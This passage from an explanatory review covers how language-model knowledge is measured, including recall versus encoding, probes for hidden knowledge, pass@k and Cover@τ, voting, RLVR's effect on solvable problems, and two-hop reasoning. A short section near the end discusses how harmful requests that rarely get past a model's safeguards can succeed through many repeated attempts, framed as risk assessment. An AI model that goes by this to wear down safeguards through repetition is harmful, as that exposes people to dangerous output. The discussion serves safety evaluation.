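The data rule out the pure form of this explanation. Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis with other thresholds, including 0.99, which a model can pass only by getting all eight responses right. At that threshold, the imaginary model would encode about 11% of the facts. The strongest real models still encoded nearly all of them, so the passages do make the facts much easier to produce.

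The size of the gap still depends heavily on which questions are included, so there is no single correct figure. GPT-5 fell short on about 35% of its encoded facts when it had to answer all four questions, but on 17% when it had to answer only the direct ones. About half of its apparent recall problem therefore comes from counting reversed questions. Counting them may well be reasonable, since someone who knows who formed a band should be able to name the band that person formed.

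The threshold of 0.5 is also a lenient test of recall. A fact passes if the model gets five of eight responses right on each of the four questions. If the responses are independent, a model with that accuracy would answer all four correctly in a single run only about 15% of the time. The threshold may be fine for comparing models, but it is low for anyone who means to rely on the answers.

### Right answers that never come up

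A model may also fail to produce a fact no matter how often it is asked. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, examined the most probable starts to a model's answer. On questions drawn from the database DBpedia, Llama-3-8B's top candidate matched the right answer 17.2% of the time, and one of its top five matched 57.9% of the time. They counted any candidate that shared three consecutive characters with the answer as a match, so some of these matches are probably accidental. Their result about instructions is easier to trust. The prompt allowed the model to reply "unsure", and when they blocked that reply, Llama-3-70B's accuracy on the most popular entities rose from 11.2% to 23.0%.

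Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a definition of knowledge that does not depend on which answer a model happens to give. It asks how well the model ranks the possible answers. Take a question, a set of right answers (there may be several ways of writing the same name) and a set of plausible wrong ones, and let some scoring method assign a number to each. The model's degree of knowledge on that question, relative to the method, is

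K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs).

Gekhman and colleagues call a score external if it uses only the model's output probabilities. They tried the probability of generating the answer, a version adjusted for length, and the probability that the model labels the answer as correct when asked to check it. Their internal score came from a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's hidden activations to estimate whether an answer is right. They say a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score ranks answers better than every external score does.

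One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. These are the scores from Gemma-2-9B:

| Candidate | Right? | Probability of generating it | Probability of labelling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
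| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. "Volvo" ranks above three wrong answers by probability of generation and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K is 3/8. The probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones, so its K is 1.

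The full experiment had about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues tested three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and drew 1,000 answers to each question. They added the reference answer if it was not among them. The internal score beat the best external one for every model and every type of question, with an average relative gap of 40%. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

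For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9%, the probe ranked the added right answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had never generated it. The information-theoretic argument in the previous section showed that samples cannot reveal more than the weights and prompt contain. These cases suggest that even a very large number of samples can reveal much less.

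### What a probe can establish

It seems unlikely that the probe learned the facts itself, because Gekhman and colleagues kept the facts in the test questions out of its training data. The probe also doesn't seem to have recognised the added answer just because it was the only candidate the model hadn't written. During training, the right answers were the model's own first choices and the wrong ones came from sampling that favoured unusual answers, so a probe that had only learned to detect what the model was likely to write would have ranked the added answer low.

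Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) raise a more general doubt in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from some premises. The model answered yes every time, although only half of the conclusions were valid. When valid and invalid conclusions were paired, a probe of the model's internals ranked the valid one higher in 96% of pairs, but the model's output probabilities already did so in 89%. The model always gave yes a higher probability than no, but the probability of yes tended to be higher when the conclusion was valid. Moving the cut-off between yes and no therefore raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without access to the model's internals.

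A badly placed cut-off cannot explain the result in *Inside-Out*, because adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking, and therefore K, unchanged. A second finding by Villuri and colleagues is more of a problem for that result. When models wrote free-form answers, ten features of the visible text predicted which answers were correct at least as well as probes of the activations did. A probe may be able to learn what correct answers tend to look like. A classifier given only the text of the candidate answers would be a useful control, but Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe only with scores based on the model's probabilities.

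Even a perfect probe would show only that the activations contain information that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, not that the model can use that information when it writes. Each question also had only one phrasing, so the experiment cannot rule out Calderon and colleagues' suggestion that what looks like hidden knowledge may often be ordinary knowledge that needs a different prompt.

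### Why thinking helps

Thinking before answering should help a model solve an equation, but it's less clear why it would help the model remember who recorded an album, which takes no steps of reasoning. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studies this question in Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B. Users can switch thinking on or off in these models without changing the weights, so any difference in recall must come from the text the model writes before it answers.

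The researchers used two sets of 1,000 questions, SimpleQA-Verified and a selection from EntityQuestions, and sampled up to 100 answers to each question. They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and the advantage often grew with k. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. Thinking therefore produced correct answers that hardly ever came up without it. Questions that need several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, but there were too few of them for this to be conclusive.

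Gekhman and colleagues then separated two mechanisms, using Gemini-2.5-Flash:

- **Extra computation.** They replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The share of correct first answers rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single copy of the sentence helped less. On SimpleQA-Verified, filler stopped helping beyond about 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text), and it never matched real thinking across the range of k.
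- **Related facts.** They extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the benefit, and worked better than filler of the same length.

In one case, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but it succeeded when the prompt listed the first nine, which it had recalled itself while thinking. The list gave the model no new evidence about Nepal, but writing it down made another fact available. In the terms of the previous section, the model moved itself into a different frame of mind.

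This method can also go wrong because the model may invent some of the facts it writes down. Gekhman and colleagues checked each intermediate fact with a web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the runs with only correct intermediate facts gave the right answer, against 26.4% of the runs with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both false intermediate facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained between runs on the same question. They did not test the effect of inserting false facts, so the evidence that invented facts cause wrong answers is only suggestive. Keeping only the runs whose intermediate facts were all correct raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions.

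Thinking also affects models differently. Calderon and colleagues found that it made correct answers more consistent in models trained to think. When they only instructed the Gemma models to reason first, the larger ones more often got at least one of eight responses right but were less often right almost every time.

### What one failure or one success tells us

One failed prompt is weak evidence that a fact is absent, though how weak depends on the model. The figures in WikiProfile imply that when GPT-5 failed at least one of the four questions about a fact with thinking off, it had still encoded the fact about 88% of the time, so the problem was usually recall. For Gemma3-1B, the figure was about 14%. The same wrong answer should therefore lead us to conclude that a very large model probably encodes the fact and that a very small one probably doesn't. Repeating the prompt has limited value,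 since some questions went unanswered even after 1,000 samples. Switching on thinking or reversing the question may be a better use of effort.

A success is similarly weak evidence of dependable knowledge. When GPT-5 recalled an encoded fact in response to both direct questions, it still failed at least one of the reversed questions about 22% of the time. Of all the facts it had encoded, it recalled only about 65% in response to all four questions. A single correct response is even weaker evidence because it may have been due to chance, whereas success on each question here required at least five correct responses out of eight.

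### Does encoding count as capability?

Encoding is the wrong measure for claims about what ordinary users can get from a model. The prompts used to test it contain roughly a hundred words of the article that states the fact, and anyone who has those words could usually read the fact in the next line of the article.

But encoding matters a great deal when a developer claims that a model lacks some dangerous piece of information. A model that recalls a fact when given the right paragraph may also recall it after thinking or further training. GPT-5 could recall 21.5% of the WikiProfile facts only with thinking. Turning thinking on gives the model no new information, so it would be odd to say that the model gained those facts when a user changed the setting.

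Facts that only a probe can detect have a weaker claim to count as part of a model's capabilities. In *Inside-Out*, the researchers had to include the right answer among the candidates and train a classifier on 2,000 questions to pick it out. For these questions, the capability belongs to the model, the classifier and the list of candidates together. A developer who wanted to show that the model had lost the information entirely would still have to explain how the classifier found it.

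## What repeated sampling shows

One attempt may understate what a model can do, so evaluators often run the same prompt many times. They usually score the results with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

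Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples solves a task, averaged over a set of tasks. It grows quickly with k. A model that solves a task in 2% of samples has a pass@100 of 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, on that task.

### Estimating pass@k

Evaluators don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of samples. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard formula when they introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. Draw n samples, where n is at least k, and count the correct ones. If there are c of them, the estimate for the task is

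1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. C(n, k) counts all the sets of k samples that one could pick from the n, and C(n − c, k) counts the sets that contain only incorrect samples. Dividing gives the share of sets that fail. With ten samples, two of them correct, and k = 5, 56 of the 252 possible sets fail, so the estimate is 78%.

Replacing p with the observed success rate c/n in the first formula gives estimates that are too low on average. For example, if a task has p = 1/2 and we draw two samples to estimate pass@2, the true value is 75%. The number of correct samples is 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The substitution gives estimates of 0%, 75% and 100%, which average 62.5%. The formula with C gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which average 75%. The formula with C is correct on average because any k of the n samples are k independent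 attempts, which all fail with probability (1 − p)^k.

Ordinary sampling makes the attempts independent, but other methods don't. In *QuasiMoTTo*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) coordinated the random draws behind a batch of samples to spread the samples over the possible outputs. Each sample on its own still followed the model's distribution exactly. On four reasoning benchmarks, the method matched the pass@k of independent sampling with 25–47% fewer samples. The standard estimator of pass@k fails for such batches, so they derived another.

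A pass@k score describes both a model and the way it was sampled, including the temperature, which controls how random the output is. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

### Somebody is right, but which one?

Pass@k resembles S_G, "somebody in the group knows", with the samples as members. All samples from one prompt have the same information about the world, so "knows" can only mean "produces the right answer". In that sense, pass@k is the probability that S_G holds for k samples. E_G, "everybody knows", corresponds to all k samples being correct, which has probability p^k, where p is the probability that a single sample is correct.

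Pass@k scores each sample separately and never combines what different samples contain, so nothing in it corresponds to distributed knowledge. Suppose a proof needs two lemmas, and one sample gets only the first right while another gets only the second right. Together the two samples contain the whole proof, but pass@2 counts both as failures.

Samples, unlike the members of a group in the standard logic, can be wrong. If two samples out of a hundred are right and the other 98 give various wrong answers, pooling them produces a contradiction rather than the answer. Someone who can already recognise the right answer must pick it out. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of the best of k samples, picked by an "oracle" that knows the tests.

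"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" measured how much unit tests help in choosing among samples. These tests run a program on chosen inputs and check the results. A version of Codex with extra training on short functions solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples, at least one program passed the tests on 77.5% of the problems. When the program with the highest average log-probability per token according to the model was chosen from the 100 without running any tests, 44.5% of the problems were solved. That improvement over one sample is only about a sixth of the improvement possible with the tests.

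### Guessing

Even "somebody knows" may overstate what pass@k shows, because a sample can be right by luck. Guessing at random among four options is right 25% of the time and gives a pass@10 of 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%, so a model with that score on a four-option test has shown no knowledge of the subject.

The same problem arises on questions without answer options if there are few plausible answers. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on probability questions whose answers took only 30 different values across the test set. With 8,192 attempts per question, the model's pass@k was 100%. Uniform guessing among the 30 values would give 97% at k = 100.

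Guessing explains much less of a pass@k score when there are many possible answers. If each guess had one chance in a million, a hundred guesses would succeed about 0.01% of the time. A pass@100 of 60% on long programs is therefore much better evidence of ability than the same score on questions with small whole-number answers. Reporting a guesser's score at the same k would show this difference.

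### How often a model succeeds

The ranking of two models may reverse as k, the number of samples per task, grows. Suppose model A always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, while model B solves every task 5% of the time. Model A solves more tasks when k is 1, but model B is expected to solve more when k is 14 or higher, if the samples are independent.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
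|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 5% |
| pass@10 | 50% | 40% |
| pass@14 | 50% | 51% |
| pass@100 | 50% | 99.4% |
| Cover@0.05 | 50% | 100% |
| Cover@0.5 | 50% | 0% |

The last two rows use Cover@τ, a score that Dragoi and colleagues proposed because pass@k hides how reliable a model is. Cover@τ is the share of tasks that a model solves with probability at least τ per attempt. A low τ includes tasks that the model solves only occasionally, and raising τ limits the score to tasks it solves more reliably. Cover@0.9 matches the standard suggested earlier, that a model knows something under a prompt if nine out of ten samples are right.

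They also proved that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ. The proof is short. The function 1 − (1 − τ)^k is zero at τ = 0 and its derivative is k(1 − τ)^(k−1), so for a single task with success probability p,

1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫₀ᵖ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ.

The integral includes a threshold τ only if the task's success probability is at least τ. Averaging over the tasks therefore multiplies the weight at each τ by the share of tasks that reach it, which is Cover@τ:

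pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ.

The weights add up to one. For k = 1 they are uniform, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. As k grows, they concentrate near τ = 0. At k = 100, 99.4% of the weight lies below τ = 0.05, so pass@100 hardly changes if a model goes from solving a task one time in twenty to solving it every time.

Cover@τ doesn't fully remove the effect of guessing. A model that guesses at random among four options has a Cover@0.25 of 100%, so τ has to be well above the rate of lucky guesses. Even with a high τ, a model that always picks option C gets credit for every question whose answer is C, unless the options are shuffled between attempts.

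### Why coverage keeps rising

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analyse what happens as the number of samples grows. They call the share of tasks with at least one correct sample *coverage*. If the model has any chance of solving a task, the probability that the task remains unsolved shrinks towards zero with more samples. Coverage therefore rises until only tasks the model never solves are left.

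Coverage, the share of tasks solved in at least one attempt, rises more slowly than the average success rate would suggest, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a model solves half of the tasks 59% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, for an average of 30%. If every task had a success rate of 30%, ten attempts would solve 97% of them. Ten attempts actually solve about 55%, because they solve nearly all of the easy tasks but under a tenth of the hard ones. After 100 attempts, coverage is still only 82%.

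This holds in general because (1 − p)^n is a convex function of p, so its average over tasks is at least as large as its value at the average p. Spreading out the success rates around the same average therefore can't reduce the share of failures. Bay and Yearick also consider success rates that follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The share of unsolved tasks then falls roughly as n^(−α). If α is 0.3, each halving of that share takes about ten times as many samples.

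Bay and Yearick tested whether coverage also rises slowly because attempts at the same task resemble one another. Across five separate batches of 256 attempts per problem, they found that each problem's success rate varied little more than chance would produce. Differences between problems accounted for almost all of the correlation in the data.

### Why voting stops helping

Without a judge, one can return the answer that appears most often across the samples. Researchers call this majority voting or self-consistency. It only counts answers, so it can't return one that no sample gave.

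With enough samples, the vote settles on whichever answer the model is most likely to give. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote among thousands of samples will almost certainly be wrong. Adding samples makes the vote less likely to be right, since a small vote can go the right way by chance. But if the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and its errors are scattered over many answers, the vote will be right even though most samples are wrong.

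Both effects are large in the data that Bay and Yearick examined. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct made 256 attempts at each of 500 competition mathematics problems:

| Measure | Share of problems |
|---|---|
| Correct on a single attempt, on average | about 27% |
| Correct in more than half of the attempts | 20% |
| Correct by vote | 45% |
| Correct in at least one attempt | 88% |

Voting did much better than a single attempt but stopped improving after about 64 samples. On almost half of the problems, the model produced the right answer at some point and the vote returned a different one. On easier school problems, with 10,000 samples each, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 100% coverage, and voting got 87% of the problems right. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards, so the sizes of these gaps may not carry over to current models, though the argument about the most frequent answer applies to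 any model.

A change that makes correct samples more common may even make the vote worse. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, studied power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete output to a power and rescales the results, so that likely outputs become likelier still. An invented case shows the difficulty:

- Three different lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, with probability 10% each.
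- One line of reasoning leads to a particular wrong answer, with probability 15%.
- The remaining 55% is spread thinly over many other outputs with different answers.

The right answer wins the vote by 30% to 15%. Raising every probability to the fourth power and rescaling leaves the thinly spread outputs with almost no probability, the right answer with about 37%, and the wrong one with about 63%. Correct samples are now more common, so pass@k has gone up, but the vote returns the wrong answer.

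When Yang and colleagues replaced ordinary voting among eight samples with power sampling, scores fell in seven of nine model-benchmark combinations, by up to 18.5 percentage points. A high pass@k means that k samples are likely to include a right answer, but it doesn't measure whether a method without a judge will pick that answer.

### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model can solve?

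The gap between occasional and dependable success is central to a dispute about training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) reported that such training raised pass@1 but often lowered pass@k at large k. With enough attempts, the base model (the model before this training) solved more problems than the trained one. Many researchers took this as evidence that the training makes a model more consistent on problems it could already solve and may shrink the set of problems it can solve.

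Dragoi and colleagues object that the base model's advantage at large k may be mostly luck. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five types of mathematics problem and tested it on an unfamiliar type. Before training, it solved 14.9% of the problems at least a fifth of the time and 1.1% at least four-fifths of the time. After training with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, these shares rose to 22.7% and 12.0%. On the probability questions, the original model did beat the trained model at large k, but its Cover@τ, the share of problems solved at least a fraction τ of the time, had already dropped sharply at τ = 0.025. An advantage that exists only at such low success rates could easily come from guessing.

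*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) argues that training can eliminate correct solutions that a model rarely produces, and proposes an explanation. GRPO compares the attempts in a small group, here eight, and gives no direct signal about a problem when all of them fail. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 92% of groups. Meanwhile, training on easier problems changes the same weights and makes the model's outputs less varied, so the rare correct solution may disappear before training rewards it. Zhou calls the resulting pattern, a higher pass@1 with a lower pass@k at large k, "pass@k inversion".

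To test this, Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad problems and then drew 256 samples for each test problem. A modified method first drew eight attempts from the unchanged base model. If at least one was correct, training on that problem went ahead as usual. If none was, a penalty for moving away from the base model's outputs replaced the reward. The results, in per cent, are averages over three training runs for each method:

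| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 39.2 | 57.8 | 69.1 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 25.1 | 49.6 | 60.8 | 68.3 |
| GRPO with the penalty | 29.0 | 58.0 | 67.9 | 73.0 |

The inversion is tiny. Ordinary GRPO was ahead of the base model up to 64 attempts and 0.8 points behind at 256. All three runs fell below the base model, but with so few runs the difference could be due to chance. On an easier set of problems there was no inversion, and the trained model scored 97.2% at 256 attempts, compared with 96.2% for the base model.

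Zhou relies more on a separate set of 3,000 problems, sorted by how often the base model solved them. On problems it solved roughly 0.2% to 10% of the time, ordinary GRPO lowered pass@256 by 39 points, while the modified method raised it by about 2. Of the problems in this range that the base model solved, 654 were lost after training with ordinary GRPO and 91 with the modified method, as the explanation predicts. However, Zhou also reports only 201 lost problems in the whole set, without explaining how one part of it could contain 654. Until this discrepancy is explained, the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

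All the sampling used a temperature of 0.6, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that more randomness helps at large k, so a trained model with less varied outputs might recover some of its losses at a higher temperature. Zhou predicts that it wouldn't, but did not test this. The scores also don't distinguish rare sound solutions from rare lucky answers, so they don't settle Dragoi and colleagues' objection.

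*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a clear test of whether training enlarges the set of problems a model can solve. After training, the model must solve problems that it couldn't solve before with the same large number of attempts. The paper argues that training can pass this test if it presents problems in a suitable sequence. Standard training struggles to pass it because when every attempt at a problem fails, there is no correct answer to reinforce.

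By this test, Zhou's modified method also enlarged the set, since its pass@256 was about 4 points above the base model's. Zhou nevertheless says that the method finds no kinds of solution that the base model lacked. Both can be true, because training may raise the success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 attempts to one in 50. The trained model would then probably solve it within 256 attempts, but the base model could already solve it occasionally. Much of the dispute is therefore about how often a model must succeed to count as able to solve a problem, and a claim about what a model "can solve" is incomplete without the number of attempts and the success rate it requires.

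### Reporting success rates with their uncertainty

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, recommend replacing pass@k with an estimate of the success rate and a range for it. Their paper, which Hariri and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses Bayesian statistics. Before any trials, every success rate between 0 and 1 counts as equally likely. After c successes in N attempts at a task, the estimated rate is

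(c + 1) / (N + 2),

and the score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks. This ranks models in exactly the same order as plain average accuracy. The method adds a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, and a rule against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap. It can also handle partly correct answers.

In tests on 11 models with 80 attempts per question, the method needed fewer attempts than pass@k to reach a stable ranking. On one mathematics competition it took about 44 attempts on average, against about 70 for the best version of pass@k, and on another about 27 against 49. These comparisons favour the method somewhat, because Hariri and colleagues defined the correct ranking by average accuracy over all 80 attempts. If pass@k correctly ranked Model B above Model A at k = 100, that ranking would still count as mistaken if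 Model A had the higher average accuracy.

In their simulations, telling a 60.8% success rate from a 62.1% one on 30 questions with 95% confidence took about 199 attempts per question. This is compatible with Bay and Yearick's calculation that 10,000 attempts at each problem are equivalent to only about two independent ones. Bay and Yearick are estimating how well the model would do on problems of that general kind, and repeating the same problems reveals little about others. The simulations measure performance only on the 30 questions. Evaluators should therefore add tasks if they want to generalise and add attempts if they care about a particular task.

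### Predicting success over many attempts

Average accuracy is of little use for measuring rare successes. Hariri and colleagues assume that all success rates are equally likely before any testing. Under that assumption, the 95% upper limit on a model's success rate is still about 2.9% after a hundred failures in a row. A model with that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once in a few hundred more attempts. The standard estimator of pass@k can't predict success over that many attempts from the first hundred, because it needs at least k samples.

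Researchers have often extended the curve by fitting a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, identify several faults in this method. The fit treats the estimates at different k as independent and equally precise, although they come from the same samples and vary in precision. The curve may also not follow a power law, or may follow one only at values of k larger than the evaluator has the compute to test.

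Kazdan and colleagues fit the spread of difficulty instead. They assume that the success rates of the tasks follow a beta distribution, and choose the α and β that make the observed numbers of successes most likely. If B is the beta function, a standard function in statistics, the predicted score is

pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β).

They also spend more of the budget on hard tasks by giving each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of tasks with the fewest attempts. This makes sense because pass@k at large k depends on success rates near zero, and it makes almost no difference whether an easy task has a success rate of 25% or 75%.

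The method was tested on mathematics problems, programming contests and AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. It used 10,000 samples in total for each set, and its predictions of pass@k were much better than those of earlier methods when checked against 10,000 actual samples per problem.

A fitted beta distribution, however, assumes that no group of tasks has a success rate of exactly zero, so the predicted pass@k always approaches 100% as k grows. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, also pool information across tasks. They tried adding a group with a zero success rate and found it particularly informative in one of the settings they studied. But a few hundred failures, or even the thousand that Gekhman and colleagues saw on some questions, look the same whether the true rate is zero or one in a million. Forecasts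 far beyond the data therefore depend on the assumed shape of the curve, especially for the rarest successes.

### When a high pass@k matters

Pass@k is still useful when answers can be checked easily and reliably, because a user can draw a hundred samples and keep the one that passes. Programs with good tests and proofs that a computer can verify come close to meeting this condition. For such work, pass@100 describes what the user will get, though the extra attempts take more compute.

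The check must be very accurate, because each additional sample gives it another chance to accept a wrong answer. Suppose a test wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect programs. If the model can't solve a problem, the test will still accept at least one of 100 attempts about 63% of the time.

A high pass@k also matters when one success in many attempts is enough to cause harm. Kazdan and colleagues point out that attacks on AI systems that usually fail on a single attempt may succeed when repeated, and that some systems have billions of interactions a day. If a harmful request gets past a model's safeguards once in 100,000 attempts, a test with 1,000 attempts will probably miss the failure, but a million attempts by users would produce about ten successes.

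How dangerous this is depends partly on whether the attacker can recognise a success. Someone trying to break into a computer finds out at once whether an attempt worked. Someone who asks a hundred times for a dangerous chemical procedure and gets 98 wrong answers may be unable to tell which two are right, and testing the answers could be slow, expensive or hazardous. Failed attempts may also alert the defender. For break-ins that leave no trace when they fail, pass@k at a large k is probably the right measure of risk. For the chemical procedure, the success rate of a single attempt and the attacker's ability to check the answers matter more.

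## Conclusions that follow only when separate answers are combined

Pass@k counts only answers that appear whole in a single sample. Suppose that one prompt elicits p, another elicits "p implies q", and no admissible prompt elicits q. Every sample for the question about q then fails, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − 0)^k = 0

for every k. Yet the answers the model does give settle q, so D_G q holds over the prompts while S_G q fails. For example, a model might name John Lennon as the performer of "Imagine" and Yoko Ono as Lennon's wife, but fail to name the wife of the performer of "Imagine". An evaluator who tests only the last question will conclude that the model lacks the answer, no matter how many samples they draw.

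### Two-step questions

Two-hop questions require combining the answers to two simpler questions. In 2022, Press and colleagues found that models of the GPT-3 family often failed them despite answering both simpler questions correctly. They defined the compositionality gap as the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong among those where it gets both steps right. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, repeated the test with newer models on 18 tasks, such as finding the birth year of a book's author. Because each step has its own prompt, the gap estimates how often combining a model's separate answers would settle a question that it gets wrong when asked directly.

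Their widest comparison used four of the tasks, with 100 examples each:

| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, smallest (1B) | 72% |
| Llama 3, largest (405B) | 39% |
| OLMo 2, smallest (1B) | 74% |
| OLMo 2, largest (32B) | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, a reasoning model | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 31% |

Larger models did better, but the improvement shrank with size, and the 405B version of Llama 3 did no better than the 70B version.

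These figures don't show that pass@k would be zero. Khandelwal and Pavlick took one answer per question, always choosing the most probable next token, so sampling more answers might have produced the right one. The models also had to infer each task from ten examples. A list of books paired with years looks like a list of publication dates, so part of the gap may come from models misreading the task.

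A model may also answer a two-hop question correctly because it stored the conclusion, rather than because it combined two facts. When Llama 3 (3B) translated a word's opposite into Spanish, its internal activations showed the English opposite before the Spanish word. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, its activations showed no trace of the director. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text, to rule out stored conclusions.

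### Facts learned separately

Experimenters who use invented facts know what the model has seen. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, made up 693 pairs of facts such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay's birthplace is Showing". They further trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on all these facts, with the two facts of a pair in separate documents. For 450 pairs, the training also included a question that requires both facts, with its answer, so that the models could learn to combine such facts. They used the other 243 pairs for testing.

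The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the combined questions when they could write out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. In the two models where the researchers could measure it, the right city was no more probable than a city taken from another question. Further samples would therefore have been right only by luck, which makes this experiment about as close to the strict case as an experiment can get.

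Two attempts to fix this failed. One forced the model to store the facts in the right order, because a model passes text through a series of layers and might be unable to use the second fact if it stores that fact in an earlier layer than the first. The other trained the model to represent the intermediate person internally.

Llama 3 8B could combine two invented facts without written reasoning if they had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. It could also sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one, such as naming the creator of a fictional person's favourite programming language after learning that the language was Scala. Over 17 sets of such facts, it recalled the invented fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time, and it answered about 20% of the combined questions. If the two kinds of recall are independent, it knew both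 facts for about 64% of the questions and combined them correctly in just under a third of those.

Balesni and colleagues left this difference unexplained, but a later experiment suggests a reason. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on invented entities. The training text stated every fact on its own, but combined only some of them. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if their second fact had served as a second step in training. If that fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance.

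The model had identified the intermediate entity by about the fifth layer. For a question about a single fact, this entity is already the answer, so the upper layers only need to pass it to the output. A two-hop question requires the upper layers to look up another fact, and they had learned to do this only for facts that had served as second steps. This would explain why the models could not use Hay's birthplace but could sometimes use the creator of Scala, since facts about Scala probably often serve as second steps in ordinary text.

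*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit with facts written in ordinary language. The models failed at two-hop questions even though they were 97% accurate on the single facts. Adding combined facts to the training text helped them answer new questions about the people in those texts, but never questions about people who had appeared only in single facts. It is therefore risky to infer from a model's success on questions about famous people that it can combine any facts it has stored.

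### Patterns scattered over many documents

Models can sometimes infer a pattern from thousands of documents, which sounds harder than joining two facts. In one experiment from *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between unknown places with names like "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 km away. No training document contained the fact that City 50337 was Paris, but the model could later identify it and name its country and a typical food. It did this without written reasoning and with none of the distances in its prompt.

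In one of the suite's five tasks, the models saw single coin flips and stated the coin's bias. In another, they saw inputs and outputs of an unknown function and wrote down a definition. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks used to test both. The ability was unreliable, though, and the models never defined some functions correctly.

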